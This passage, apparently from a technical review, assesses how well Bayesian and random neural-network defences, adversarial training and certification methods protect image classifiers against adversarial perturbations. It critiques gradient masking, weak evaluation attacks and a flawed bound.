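On MNIST, the penalised BNN had 94.0% accuracy under direct PGD but only 54.3% on attack images transferred from other networks. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 54.3%, and the PGD result must come largely from gradient masking. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that masking may play a part. On transferred images, the penalties alone left both networks slightly less accurate than an ordinary one. Nearly all the improvement on these images came from offline training, and on MNIST that training worked better without the penalties.

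The CIFAR-10 network does not show this reversal, and Bender and colleagues take that as evidence of real robustness. At a budget of 0.035, the penalised BNN classified 47.8% correctly, slightly above Adv-BNN's published 45.4%. With offline training as well, accuracy was 73.2% at a budget of 0.015 and still 73.0% at 0.07. The attack was probably too weak, because a much larger budget should lower accuracy by more than that. The main CIFAR-10 attack took 40 steps of 0.001, which can move a pixel by at most 0.04 from its starting value. If the tests at larger budgets used the same steps, they could not use those budgets fully.

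The penalties may not save much computation either. They require ten gradients per image, about as many as ten-step PGD, and training must then differentiate those gradients again.

### Treating the attacker as a random channel

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* tries to repair Ye and Zhu's approach by starting from a joint distribution. It represents the attacker as a random channel p(x′ | x, w), which gives the probability that an original picture x arrives as x′. The channel can be random noise, a gradient attack with noise added, a mixture of several attacks, or a second network that learns to generate changes to the picture.

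The channel can be used to protect a network trained only on clean data. When a picture x′ arrives, the defence treats the original x as unknown and averages the predictions over possible originals. In the simplest version, the possible originals are the training pictures, and each counts in proportion to the probability that the channel would turn it into x′. An "online" version also favours draws of the network's weights that make x′ more probable. Even with only 5 draws and 100 training pictures, this raised the time per MNIST digit from 1.6 milliseconds to almost 2.5 seconds.

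The other use is in training, where the likelihood of each label becomes the average of p(y | x′, w) over the channel. Multiplying these averages by the prior gives what the paper calls a robust posterior. Ordinary adversarial training is the limiting case in which the channel always returns the worst-case picture, the prior is flat, and we keep only the most probable weights.

This is Bayesian inference under the artificial assumption that someone corrupted each picture before it was labelled, although the designer knows that the labels belong to the clean pictures. The robust posterior therefore differs from the posterior given the clean data, much as in the example with x = 0.02y.

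The implementation also departs from the model because the attacks used in training depend on the label, while the channel p(x′ | x, w) does not. For example, if a network gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5, an attacker who knows the correct label might reduce that label's probability to 0.3. The likelihood is then 0.3 whichever label is correct, so the two values add up to 0.6, but a proper likelihood must add up to 1 over the possible labels.

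A further approximation probably makes the network more robust, although the paper does not report a comparison with the exact objective. The exact objective contains the logarithm of an average over attacks, which is hard to optimise, so the paper uses Jensen's inequality to replace it with the average of the logarithms. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.9 on one attacked copy of a picture and 0.01 on another. In the gradient of the exact objective, the first copy has 99% of the weight, although the network already classifies it correctly. The approximation weights both copies equally, so training also has to deal with the second, more harmful one.

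### Results on MNIST, Wine and Energy

All the networks in the paper's experiments are mean-field BNNs, and PGD runs for 50 steps. For MNIST, the attacks have an L2 budget of 2, enough to change all 784 pixels by 0.07 each. The table also gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which here is the average cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, and giving every class equal probability results in an NLL of 2.30.

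| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | NLL, clean | NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 32% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 44% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| One-step attacks plus noise | 96% | 81% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Mixture of attacks and noise | 97% | 86% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Learned attacker | 96% | 81% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Online defence at prediction | 89% | 83% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

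The paper also uses a version of PGD+ whose second stage makes the network less certain, whereas the second stage of Feng and colleagues' version makes it more certain. Reducing certainty partly undoes the first stage, and the undefended network kept 53% accuracy under this version of PGD+, so PGD is the harder test.

The defence at prediction had the highest accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was only 89%, which the paper attributes to smoothing the predictions too much. Its probabilities were also poor. A simpler version, which weights all draws equally, had an NLL of 10.18 on clean digits with 87% accuracy. If its predictions had only been too even, its NLL would have been close to 2.30 at worst, so some of its errors must have been extremely confident.

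The Wine and Energy datasets test regression, where the network predicts a number, either the quality of a wine or the energy efficiency of a building. This table gives the root-mean-square error, and the budget is again 2.

| Defence | Wine error, clean | Wine error, PGD | Wine NLL, PGD | Energy error, clean | Energy error, PGD | Energy NLL, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 15.19 | 149.05 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 160.89 |
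| Adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.46 | 22.88 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 13.09 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 3.33 |
| Learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.34 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 3.48 |
| Online defence | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.35 | 2.96 | 3.19 | 7.23 |

The mixture and the learned attacker beat adversarial training by a wide margin on all three datasets. The online defence's error on Wine hardly changes under attack, but it is already high without one. A model whose predictions depended little on its inputs would show the same pattern.

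### Does the gain come from Bayesian inference?

The paper attributes the gain to its explicit model of uncertainty about the attacker. On MNIST, adversarial training and "one-step attacks plus noise" both use half clean and half attacked pictures, and the stated difference is that the second adds noise. The noise raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%. Both networks have a distribution over their weights, so having one cannot explain the difference. Adding the same noise to the training pictures does not require Bayesian inference.

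The variety of attacks seems to matter less than the noise. Training on the full mixture gave only 3 points higher accuracy under PGD than training on one-step attacks with noise, and the latter's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6 points across three test sets. The mixture is also less varied than its name suggests, since 40% of it is plain noise and the rest is one-step attacks on three different losses.

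The size of the gain also depends on a weak baseline, a network adversarially trained on one-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues had found such training inadequate at large budgets, and the paper did not train a network on multi-step PGD. The baseline classified only 44% of digits correctly under a one-step attack, the kind it had trained on. On a fourth dataset, of California house prices, its error under PGD was 1.69, about four times the undefended network's 0.43, so the adversarial training there probably went wrong in some way.

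The paper does not report two controls that would help to separate the possible causes. A BNN trained on plain noise alone would show how much the attacks contribute, and an ordinary network trained on the full mixture would show whether the distribution over weights adds anything.

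## Whether a better posterior approximation buys robustness, and at what cost

Nearly all adversarially trained BNNs use a mean-field posterior, so their small gains might reflect that crude approximation rather than a limit of Bayesian inference. HMC, the most accurate method, gave no clear advantage in tests by Feng and colleagues, but those networks were trained only on clean images. A more accurate posterior might still help a network trained on adversarial examples.

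### What a mean-field posterior leaves out

Suppose a classifier computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two pixels x₁ and x₂ have equal values in every training picture. The data then determine the sum w₁ + w₂, say to within 0.1, but reveal nothing about the difference w₁ − w₂. If each weight has a normal prior with standard deviation 1, the true posterior gives each a standard deviation of 0.71 and a correlation ρ of −0.99 with the other. A mean-field fit has to make the weights independent, so any noise in one disturbs the sum. It responds by reducing the noise in both:

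mean-field variance = true variance · (1 − ρ²)

The mean-field fit gives each weight a standard deviation of only 0.10. The difference w₁ − w₂ has a standard deviation of 0.14 under this fit and 1.41 under the true posterior.

An attacker who raises one pixel by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.3 typically changes f by 0.42 in a draw from the true posterior, but by only 0.04 in a mean-field draw. Individual draws from the true posterior are therefore easier to fool. In both cases, averaging over draws cancels the effect on f if the average difference is zero. In this example, a better approximation restores the disagreement between draws but does not make the averaged prediction more robust.

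Mean-field noise also shrinks as the training set grows. By the earlier formula, 1/σ² = 1/s₀² + N·h, a weight with curvature h = 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.05 has a posterior standard deviation of 0.0045 after 50,000 pictures and 0.001 after a million. If most weights have this little noise, the network is nearly deterministic, and averaging over weight draws changes little.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Network through Hierarchical Variational Inference* proposes a remedy for this loss of randomness. A hierarchical model adds a level above the weights, so that the prior's own settings are also unknown and the network learns them. In the simplest scheme of this kind, each weight's prior takes the width that suits it best, and the KL penalty becomes

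½ · log(1 + μ²/σ²)

For a weight with mean 0.1 and standard deviation σ = 0.05, a fixed prior of width 0.05 pushes the noise neither up nor down, because σ already equals the prior's width. The new penalty still falls as σ grows, so it favours more noise. But moving the mean from zero to 0.1 adds only 0.8 to the new penalty, compared with 2.0 under the fixed prior, so the new penalty protects less against memorising the training data.

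Adding more noise does not necessarily make a network more robust. PNI's apparent gain disappeared when the attack averaged gradients over random draws of the noise. A method that keeps a BNN's variances large needs to be tested with the same attack, using enough draws to average out the larger noise.

Mean-field inference also captures only one of the posterior's many peaks. *LiBRe* (Deng, 2021), which develops a Bayesian detector of adversarial examples, notes that inference methods that take little compute often collapse onto one peak, which makes their uncertainty estimates unreliable. It also reports that BNNs tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks unless the designer sharpens the posterior, making it narrower than Bayes' rule prescribes. Adv-BNN sharpens its posterior with the factor α = 1/50.

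Covering more peaks of the posterior helps only if they correspond to different functions. Swapping two hidden units together with their incoming and outgoing weights gives a new setting of the weights but the same classifier, with the same adversarial examples. *Bella* cites a conjecture that many of the peaks may arise this way.

### Storing several networks

A sampling method can represent a posterior of any shape, but it has to store the weights it samples. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to ordinary training steps, so that the weights move through the posterior while each step uses only a small batch of images. *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* describes storing many copies of a large network's weights as potentially prohibitive. Its method trains a second network to generate new weights on demand, and the paper claims that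 this loses no performance in several applications of BNNs.

Making only the last part of the network random takes less computation. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* that a random classifier on top of fixed image features gives enough protection. However, they computed their adversarial examples on a deterministic network, so their result concerns transferred attacks. A white-box attacker could target the fixed features, which are the same for every draw of the weights.

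Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD) stores a small number of complete networks, called particles, and trains them together. Doan and colleagues used ten. If L(θⱼ) is the loss of particle j, each step moves particle i by

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ∇L(θⱼ) − (γ/n) ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

where η is the step size, n is the number of particles, and both gradients are with respect to θⱼ. The kernel k measures how close two particles are:

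k(θ, θ′) = exp( −‖θ − θ′‖² / (2h²) )

The kernel equals 1 for identical particles and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term moves each particle to lower the loss, using its neighbours' loss gradients as well as its own. The second term pushes particles apart so that they don't all settle on the same peak. The constant γ sets the strength of this push, and h is the median distance between particles.

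The push between particles is very weak in a large network. If two particles have ten million weights that typically differ by 0.02, they are about 63 apart. With ten particles and γ = 0.01, the values Doan and colleagues used, the combined push on one particle is then less than 0.0001 per unit of step size. Over 100,000 plain gradient steps with η = 0.01, it would move the particle by less than 0.1, so most of the diversity must come from the random starting points.

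The gradients from the other nine particles matter much more. At the median distance the kernel value is 0.61, so these particles supply about 84% of the total weight in the first term. Their gradients were computed for other settings of the network weights, so they may not lower the loss of the particle that uses them.

It is also unclear which posterior the particles represent. If L is the average loss per picture, as is usual, γ/n = 0.001 corresponds to a training set of 1,000 pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The formula also contains no prior, although a penalty on large weights could supply one. The particles cover a wider range of weights than a single bell curve, but they may still not be an accurate sample from the posterior.

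### The information-gain defence

Doan and colleagues combine SVGD with adversarial training and a penalty on the network's uncertainty. Their measure of information gain is the disagreement between draws, as Gal and Smith defined it. They reason that a robust network should learn as much from an attacked picture as from the original, so the two should cause equal disagreement. Training minimises

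L(x_adv) + λ · | disagreement(x) − disagreement(x_adv) |

where L(x_adv) is the cross-entropy loss on attacked pictures, averaged over the particles. The weight λ is 5 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on STL-10. For each batch, the algorithm runs ten steps of PGD against the average gradient of all ten particles, then updates every particle with the SVGD rule.

The penalty does not depend on whether the predictions are right. Suppose there are two classes and all ten networks give the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the clean picture. If an attack makes all ten give the wrong class that probability instead, their disagreement is unchanged, so the penalty is zero and the total loss is the cross-entropy of 4.6. If the attack fools only five networks, the cross-entropy falls to 2.3, but with λ = 5 the penalty is 3.2 and the total is 5.5. The total loss is therefore lower when all ten networks are wrong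 than when only five are. It is still lowest when all ten are right, so the penalty may help by forcing the particles to agree, but it works against the diversity that SVGD is supposed to provide. Doan and colleagues note that the penalty has a trivial solution in which all particles collapse to one point, and they rely on SVGD to prevent this.

They also prove a bound on how much an attack can change the network's risk. Let R be the probability that a label drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities is wrong, and R_adv the same probability on attacked pictures. Their proposition is

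|R_adv − R| ≤ 1 − E[ exp( r − λ · |Δ| ) ]

where Δ is the difference in disagreement, E is the average over pictures, and r is the average over particles of Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x_adv), summed over classes c. The argument has three steps:

1. Draw one label from the clean prediction and another from the attacked prediction. If exactly one of them is wrong, the two labels must differ, so the change in risk is at most the probability that they differ.
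2. That probability is 1 − Σ p(c | x) p(c | x_adv).
3. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of this last sum is at least r, which gives the bound without the term in Δ.

Adding −λ|Δ| to the exponent only makes the right side larger. The proposition remains true, but the bound is tighter without the information gain, so the proposition gives no reason to penalise Δ.

The appendix tries to derive a tighter bound in which the information gain does matter. It replaces r with a larger quantity, −KL − λ|Δ|, where KL is the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. This makes the right side smaller, so it may no longer be an upper bound. For example, if ten identical two-class networks give the true class a probability of 0.5 on a clean picture and 0.4 on the attacked one, the risk rises by 0.1 and Δ is zero, but the claimed bound is only 0.02.

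Even a correct bound of this type covers only the attacked pictures already computed, and a stronger attack could produce a larger gap. A bad classifier can also have a small gap, since a network that ignores its input has none. The support for the penalty is therefore experimental. Doan and colleagues report that the measured gap on test pictures is smaller with the penalty than without it.

### How much of the gain comes from the posterior?

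On STL-10, Doan and colleagues tested SVGD with and without the information-gain penalty. They attacked every Bayesian network with 20-step PGD, averaging the gradients over ten draws or particles at each step:

| Training | Clean | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one network | 63.2% | 46.7% | 27.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Adv-BNN, mean-field | 59.9% | 47.9% | 31.4% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
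| Ten particles | 63.6% | 54.2% | 36.6% | 24.3% | 19.4% |
| Ten particles with information gain | 64.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% | 34.9% | 27.3% |

Replacing the mean-field posterior with particles added 5.2 points at a budget of 0.035, and the penalty added another 11.6. The training objective therefore contributed more than two thirds of the improvement at this budget, and the better approximation contributed the rest. At 0.07, particles added 10.3 points and the penalty added 7.9.

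Part of the difference may also come from the training attack. The Adv-BNN in the table was trained on attacks that used one draw per step, whereas the particles were trained on attacks that used averaged gradients. Compared with the Adv-BNN that Zimmermann trained on averaged gradients, the particles are 5 to 6 points more accurate at budgets of 0.035 and 0.07, and 10 points more accurate on clean data. They also beat his retuned adversarial training at both budgets.

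But the particles are ten full networks, and ensembles usually do better than single networks without any Bayesian theory. Doan and colleagues do not report a comparison with ten adversarially trained networks that have different random starts and no push between them, which would isolate the effect of SVGD. In the *Bella* experiments, there was little difference between such an ensemble and SVGD on clean pictures. With five full-size networks, the ensemble had 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the SVGD particles had 97.6%, with a reported spread of 0.3 points for each.

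The attack is another reason for caution. Every prediction uses all ten particles, so the defence is deterministic and an attacker can compute its exact gradient. Doan and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of the ten separate losses, which concentrates the attack on networks that are already wrong, as in the earlier example with three draws.

Their own transfer test suggests that the problem is serious. They attacked one particle at a time with a budget of 0.015. That particle classified 0% of the altered pictures correctly, while the others still got most of them right. Unless they kept only the successful attacks, each particle is very fragile by itself, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps 46.7% accuracy on STL-10 at the same budget. The ensemble's robustness would then depend on how hard it is to fool several particles at once, and an attack on the averaged prediction or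 averaged logits is better suited to doing that.

Doan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD for more than 20 steps and by trying Square Attack. The extra steps made little difference, but more steps cannot fix an attack that maximises the wrong loss. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.07, Square Attack left 63.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 16.9% for PGD. Square Attack was so much weaker that it could not reveal whether PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

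### Building particles from one pretrained network

Ten copies of a small network fit easily on a graphics processor, but ten copies of a large pretrained model may not. *Bella*, which has several of the same authors as the information-gain defence, avoids storing full copies. It starts from one pretrained weight matrix θ₀ with d₁ rows and d₂ columns, and gives each particle its own small change:

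θᵢ = θ₀ + BᵢAᵢ

Bᵢ has d₁ rows and r columns, Aᵢ has r rows and d₂ columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d₁ or d₂. A full change to a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 adjustable numbers, but with r = 4 the two factors have 6,144 in total. Training applies SVGD to the factors and leaves θ₀ fixed.

The main experiments fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Fine-tuning one copy involves 113 million weights. Five full-size particles have 567 million weights and take up 2,222 megabytes of storage, while five *Bella* particles have 1.84 million trainable weights and take up 439 megabytes, including the shared network. With *Bella*, the number of particles hardly affects memory use. Training one hundred *Bella* particles needed 5.2 gigabytes, less than the 6.7 gigabytes for three full-size ones. A prediction still requires a separate pass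 through the network for every particle, because each particle changes the network's internal layers.

*Bella* loses little clean accuracy compared with full-size particles:

| Dataset | One network | Five full-size particles | Five *Bella* particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.1% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.9% | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| DomainNet (several visual styles) | 69.8% | 83.7% | 81.4% |

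The particles' probabilities were also more reliable. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it was 8.1 for the single network, 1.0 for *Bella* and 0.55 for full-size particles.

The evidence on adversarial examples is much weaker. The paper tested robustness only with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and plotted the results without listing the accuracies. *Bella* was more robust than a single network but slightly less robust than full-size particles. The paper attributes the gap to the greater diversity of full-size particles, which can differ in all of their weights. Elsewhere it names adversarial robustness as the only area where *Bella* does not match full-size methods.

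That explanation is plausible, because all *Bella* particles share θ₀, and a perturbation that exploits it may fool them all. But FGSM is too weak an attack to settle the question, even for full-size particles.

*Bella* also works with LLaVA, a model with seven billion weights that answers questions about pictures. Accuracy rose from the single model's 91.6% to 92.5% on yes/no questions, and from 58.7% to 60.2% on numerical questions. A plain ensemble of low-rank changes, without the SVGD push, scored slightly below the single model on both. These tests did not involve adversarial examples.

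*Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* replaces a transformer's fixed attention weights with learned distributions. These weights determine how much each word or image patch influences the others. The method can convert pretrained models, and the paper claims better accuracy and robustness to attack than ordinary attention on language tasks. This result doesn't carry over to image classifiers, because attacks on text replace or rearrange words instead of shifting pixel values within a set limit.

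### What the same effort buys in adversarial training

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since the baselines these defences beat. In a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026, the best network on CIFAR-10 classified 93.7% of clean images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255. It is a very large residual network trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.0% under the same attack.

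Some of the progress came without more data or larger networks. A 2022 method reached 58.0% accuracy with the same architecture as the leaderboard's Mądry entry and no additional images. Another reached 52.5% with the much smaller ResNet-18. Adding one million synthetic images raised the accuracy of a similar 18-layer network to 56.7%.

None of the leaderboard's entries is a Bayesian or random defence, but RobustBench excludes networks with randomness in their predictions, so this does not show that such defences fail. Its maintainers argue that random defences often make gradient attacks harder without substantially improving robustness, though they make an exception for defences with concrete guarantees. RobustBench does allow ensembles, and several are listed. Doan and colleagues' ten particles form a fixed ensemble, so a version that uses all ten for every prediction would not break the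 rule against randomness.

HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, which collects self-reported results from papers, lists Stochastic-LWTA at 92.3% accuracy on clean pictures and 82.6% under AutoAttack. In this random network, groups of units compete at random to pass on their signals. Its AutoAttack score would put it 9 points above the RobustBench leader, but AutoAttack is unreliable for random networks, as the tests on random transformations showed. AutoAttack also overstated the robustness of k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence with competing units. RobustBench lists that defence at 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% under a better attack. Stochastic-LWTA must be tested against an attack with averaged gradients and many draws before its score can be compared with the leaderboard.

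The table below compares computational requirements and results on CIFAR-10. Size is relative to one ordinary network of the same design, and the training step figure is the number of gradient computations for one batch. The figures for networks trained without attacks come from Feng and colleagues and from *Bella*, those for VGG-16 from Doan and colleagues, and the last two rows from RobustBench.

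| Method | Size | Gradients per training step | Passes per prediction | Clean | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, ResNet-18 | 1 | 1 | 100 | near ordinary network | 4.2% | PGD, 40 steps, 10 draws, 8/255 |
| Mean-field BNN, ResNet-18 | 2 | 1 | 100 | near ordinary network | 5.3% | PGD, 40 steps, 10 draws, 8/255 |
| Five full-size particles, CLIP | 5 | 5 | 5 | 97.6% | plotted only | FGSM |
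| *Bella*, five particles, CLIP | 1.01 | 5 | 5 | 97.6% | plotted only | FGSM |
| Adversarial training, VGG-16 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 80.3% | 31.1% | PGD, 20 steps, 0.035 |
| Adv-BNN, VGG-16 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 79.7% | 37.7% | PGD, 20 steps, 10 draws, 0.035 |
| Ten particles with information gain, VGG-16 | 10 | about 120 | 10 | 83.6% | 50.2% | PGD, 20 steps, averaged over particles, 0.035 |
| Adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 1 | not listed | 1 | 85.7% | 52.5% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
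| Adversarial training, largest network | 1 | not listed | 1 | 93.7% | 73.7% | AutoAttack, 8/255 |

The information-gain defence needs about 120 gradients per image. Ten attack steps on ten networks take 100, and updating every network on both the clean and the attacked image takes another 20. This is roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary adversarial training with ten attack steps.

Interpolating between its results at 0.015 and 0.035 suggests an accuracy of about 55% at 8/255. The single ResNet-18 reached 52.5% under AutoAttack, with higher clean accuracy and one pass per prediction. Ten networks with a better posterior approximation therefore did about as well as one small network with a better adversarial training recipe. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, and the particles also faced the weaker attack. A designer could train the particles with the better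 recipe too, and the value of the posterior would then be their gain over an ordinary ensemble of the same size.

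## What can be proved about random classifiers

Every robust accuracy in the comparison above is an upper limit, because a stronger attack could still lower it. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change within the budget alters the label, or that one does so with at most a stated probability. Such proofs work with networks of any size for fixed noise on the pixels, but have so far covered only small networks or small changes for learned weight noise.

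### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classify many such noisy copies of the picture, and choose the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. They prove that the winner stays the same under any change to the picture whose L2 length is below

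R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, which is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and −1.28 for p = 0.1. With these two probabilities and σ = 0.25, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32.

The proof looks for the classifier that would be easiest to fool. Suppose there are two labels, and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of copies by δ. This does the most harm if the boundary between the labels is a flat wall at right angles to δ, 1.28σ away from the picture. The share of copies labelled "cat" then falls to

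Φ( 1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ )

where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. With σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.16 leaves 74% of the copies labelled "cat", and a change of 0.32 leaves 50%. Any other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well. Without more information about the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius, although a particular network may be much more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that no change can fool, yet the formula certifies an arbitrarily small radius for one of its inputs.

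An L2 radius of 0.32 is small compared with the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. A guarantee of radius 0.32 covers all L-infinity perturbations only up to a size of about 1.5/255.

It is also impossible to compute p₁ exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, that limit is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.25 the largest radius this method can certify is about 0.95. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies, but the method abstains if the vote is too close, and an attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie.

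More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that get the right label with a radius at least as large as the one stated. On ImageNet, the best results in 2019 for each radius were:

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

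Later work kept the same theorem but used better classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 71% at a radius of 0.5. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used a diffusion model as the classifier and certified more than 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5.

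The theorem also allows the classifier to be random, so a designer could put a BNN behind the pixel noise and draw new weights for every noisy copy of the image. RSE nearly has this form, since it adds noise with σ = 0.2 to the pixels and more noise inside the network. It averages probabilities instead of counting votes, but a later version of the theorem covers averages too. With two classes and an average probability of 0.9 for the right label, RSE's radius is 0.2 × 1.28, or 0.26.

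Only the pixel noise counts towards σ in this formula. A BNN without pixel noise has σ = 0, so its radius is zero however much its weights vary. Averaging over a posterior could still help by making the network more accurate on noisy copies, but any other improvement in training could do the same.

### Two guarantees for a Bayesian network

Certificates for weight noise need a different argument, and they come in two kinds. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a single network drawn from the posterior has no adversarial example near a given picture:

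P_safe = Prob over w [ f(x′, w) is right for every x′ within the budget ]

The other kind of property concerns the label that the BNN chooses after averaging its predictions over weight draws. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) calls the two kinds probabilistic robustness and decision robustness, and gives upper and lower bounds on both for HMC and variational posteriors.

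P_safe can be low even when the averaged prediction withstands the attack. In the earlier two-input classifier, where the data never determine the weight w₂, an attacker who may change only x₂ can fool about half of the weight draws. P_safe is therefore about 0.5, but the averaged prediction keeps the right label. With 100 unused inputs instead of one, almost every draw is vulnerable and P_safe is practically zero, although the exact average still gives the right label.

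The vanishing-gradient theorem of Bortolussi and colleagues describes exactly this situation, so a low P_safe is no evidence against it. A high P_safe does protect the average. If a share P_safe of the draws give the true class a probability above a on every permitted picture, the average probability of that class is at least

a · P_safe

With a = 0.9, P_safe has to exceed 0.56 to keep the average above one half, which is enough to fix the label.

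### Adding up safe boxes of weights

Checking a single network for adversarial examples is already a hard computational problem, and a BNN contains infinitely many networks. Wicker and colleagues get round this by checking whole boxes of weights at once:

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior and put an interval around each weight, a few standard deviations wide. Together these intervals form a box.
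2. Give each pixel an interval too, from its value minus the budget to its value plus the budget.
3. Pass the intervals through the network, layer by layer, to get limits on every output.
4. If the lowest possible score of the true class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, every network in the box is safe.
5. Compute the posterior probability of the box, and add up the probabilities of all safe boxes that do not overlap.

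The sum is a lower bound on P_safe. As an example of step 3, suppose a unit has one weight between 0.9 and 1.1 with an input between 0.4 and 0.6, and another weight between −0.2 and 0.1 with an input between 0.5 and 0.7. The first product lies between 0.36 and 0.66 and the second between −0.14 and 0.07, so their sum lies between 0.22 and 0.73. These limits are valid but often too wide, because the method lets every value take its worst case independently, even where that combination is impossible. The excess width grows from layer to layer. Replacing intervals with linear limits tightens the bounds but takes more computation.

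Boxes are also harder to use with large networks, because a box contains a draw only if every weight falls inside its interval. A normally distributed weight has a 99.7% chance of falling within three standard deviations of its mean, but with 1,000 independent weights, a box of that width contains only about 7% of the posterior. An MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 units has about 42,000 weights. Its box must extend four standard deviations on each side of every mean to cover 7% of the posterior, and five to cover 98%. Wider boxes make the output limits looser, and the check in step 4 then fails.

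A BNN is therefore easiest to certify when its weights hardly vary. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) points out that the standard deviations in the earlier MNIST networks were only about 0.00001. Those networks were almost deterministic, so certifying them provides little evidence about the value of learned noise.

Batten and colleagues also found an error in the code of Wicker and colleagues. The code added up the probabilities of the intervals for each weight and multiplied the sums, which counts combinations that lie in no box. Suppose there are two weights. One box covers the lower half of both distributions, and another covers the upper half of both. Each box has a probability of 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. The faulty code would give (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. The error made the reported bounds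 much too high, although the published method was right.

Batten and colleagues get tighter bounds by starting with a small box and enlarging it until the check fails. A refined version uses the gradient of the output with respect to the weights to extend the box further in directions that leave the right label safe. On one CIFAR-10 picture, this raised the bound on P_safe from 36.5% to 97.8%. The table compares the average bounds from the corrected earlier method and the refined one for six of their nine networks, with both methods allowed the same number of checks. The first five networks classify MNIST, and the weight counts exclude biases.

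| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Budget | Earlier method | Refined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 406,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 1.9 million | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 × 50, wider noise | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 150, wider noise | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | last three layers random | 0 | 22.0% | 35.6% |

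The usual MNIST budget is 0.3, and 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. The listed budget for the CIFAR-10 network is zero. If that entry is right, the bound certifies only that 35.6% of draws, on average, label the original picture correctly, and it gives no guarantee against attacks.

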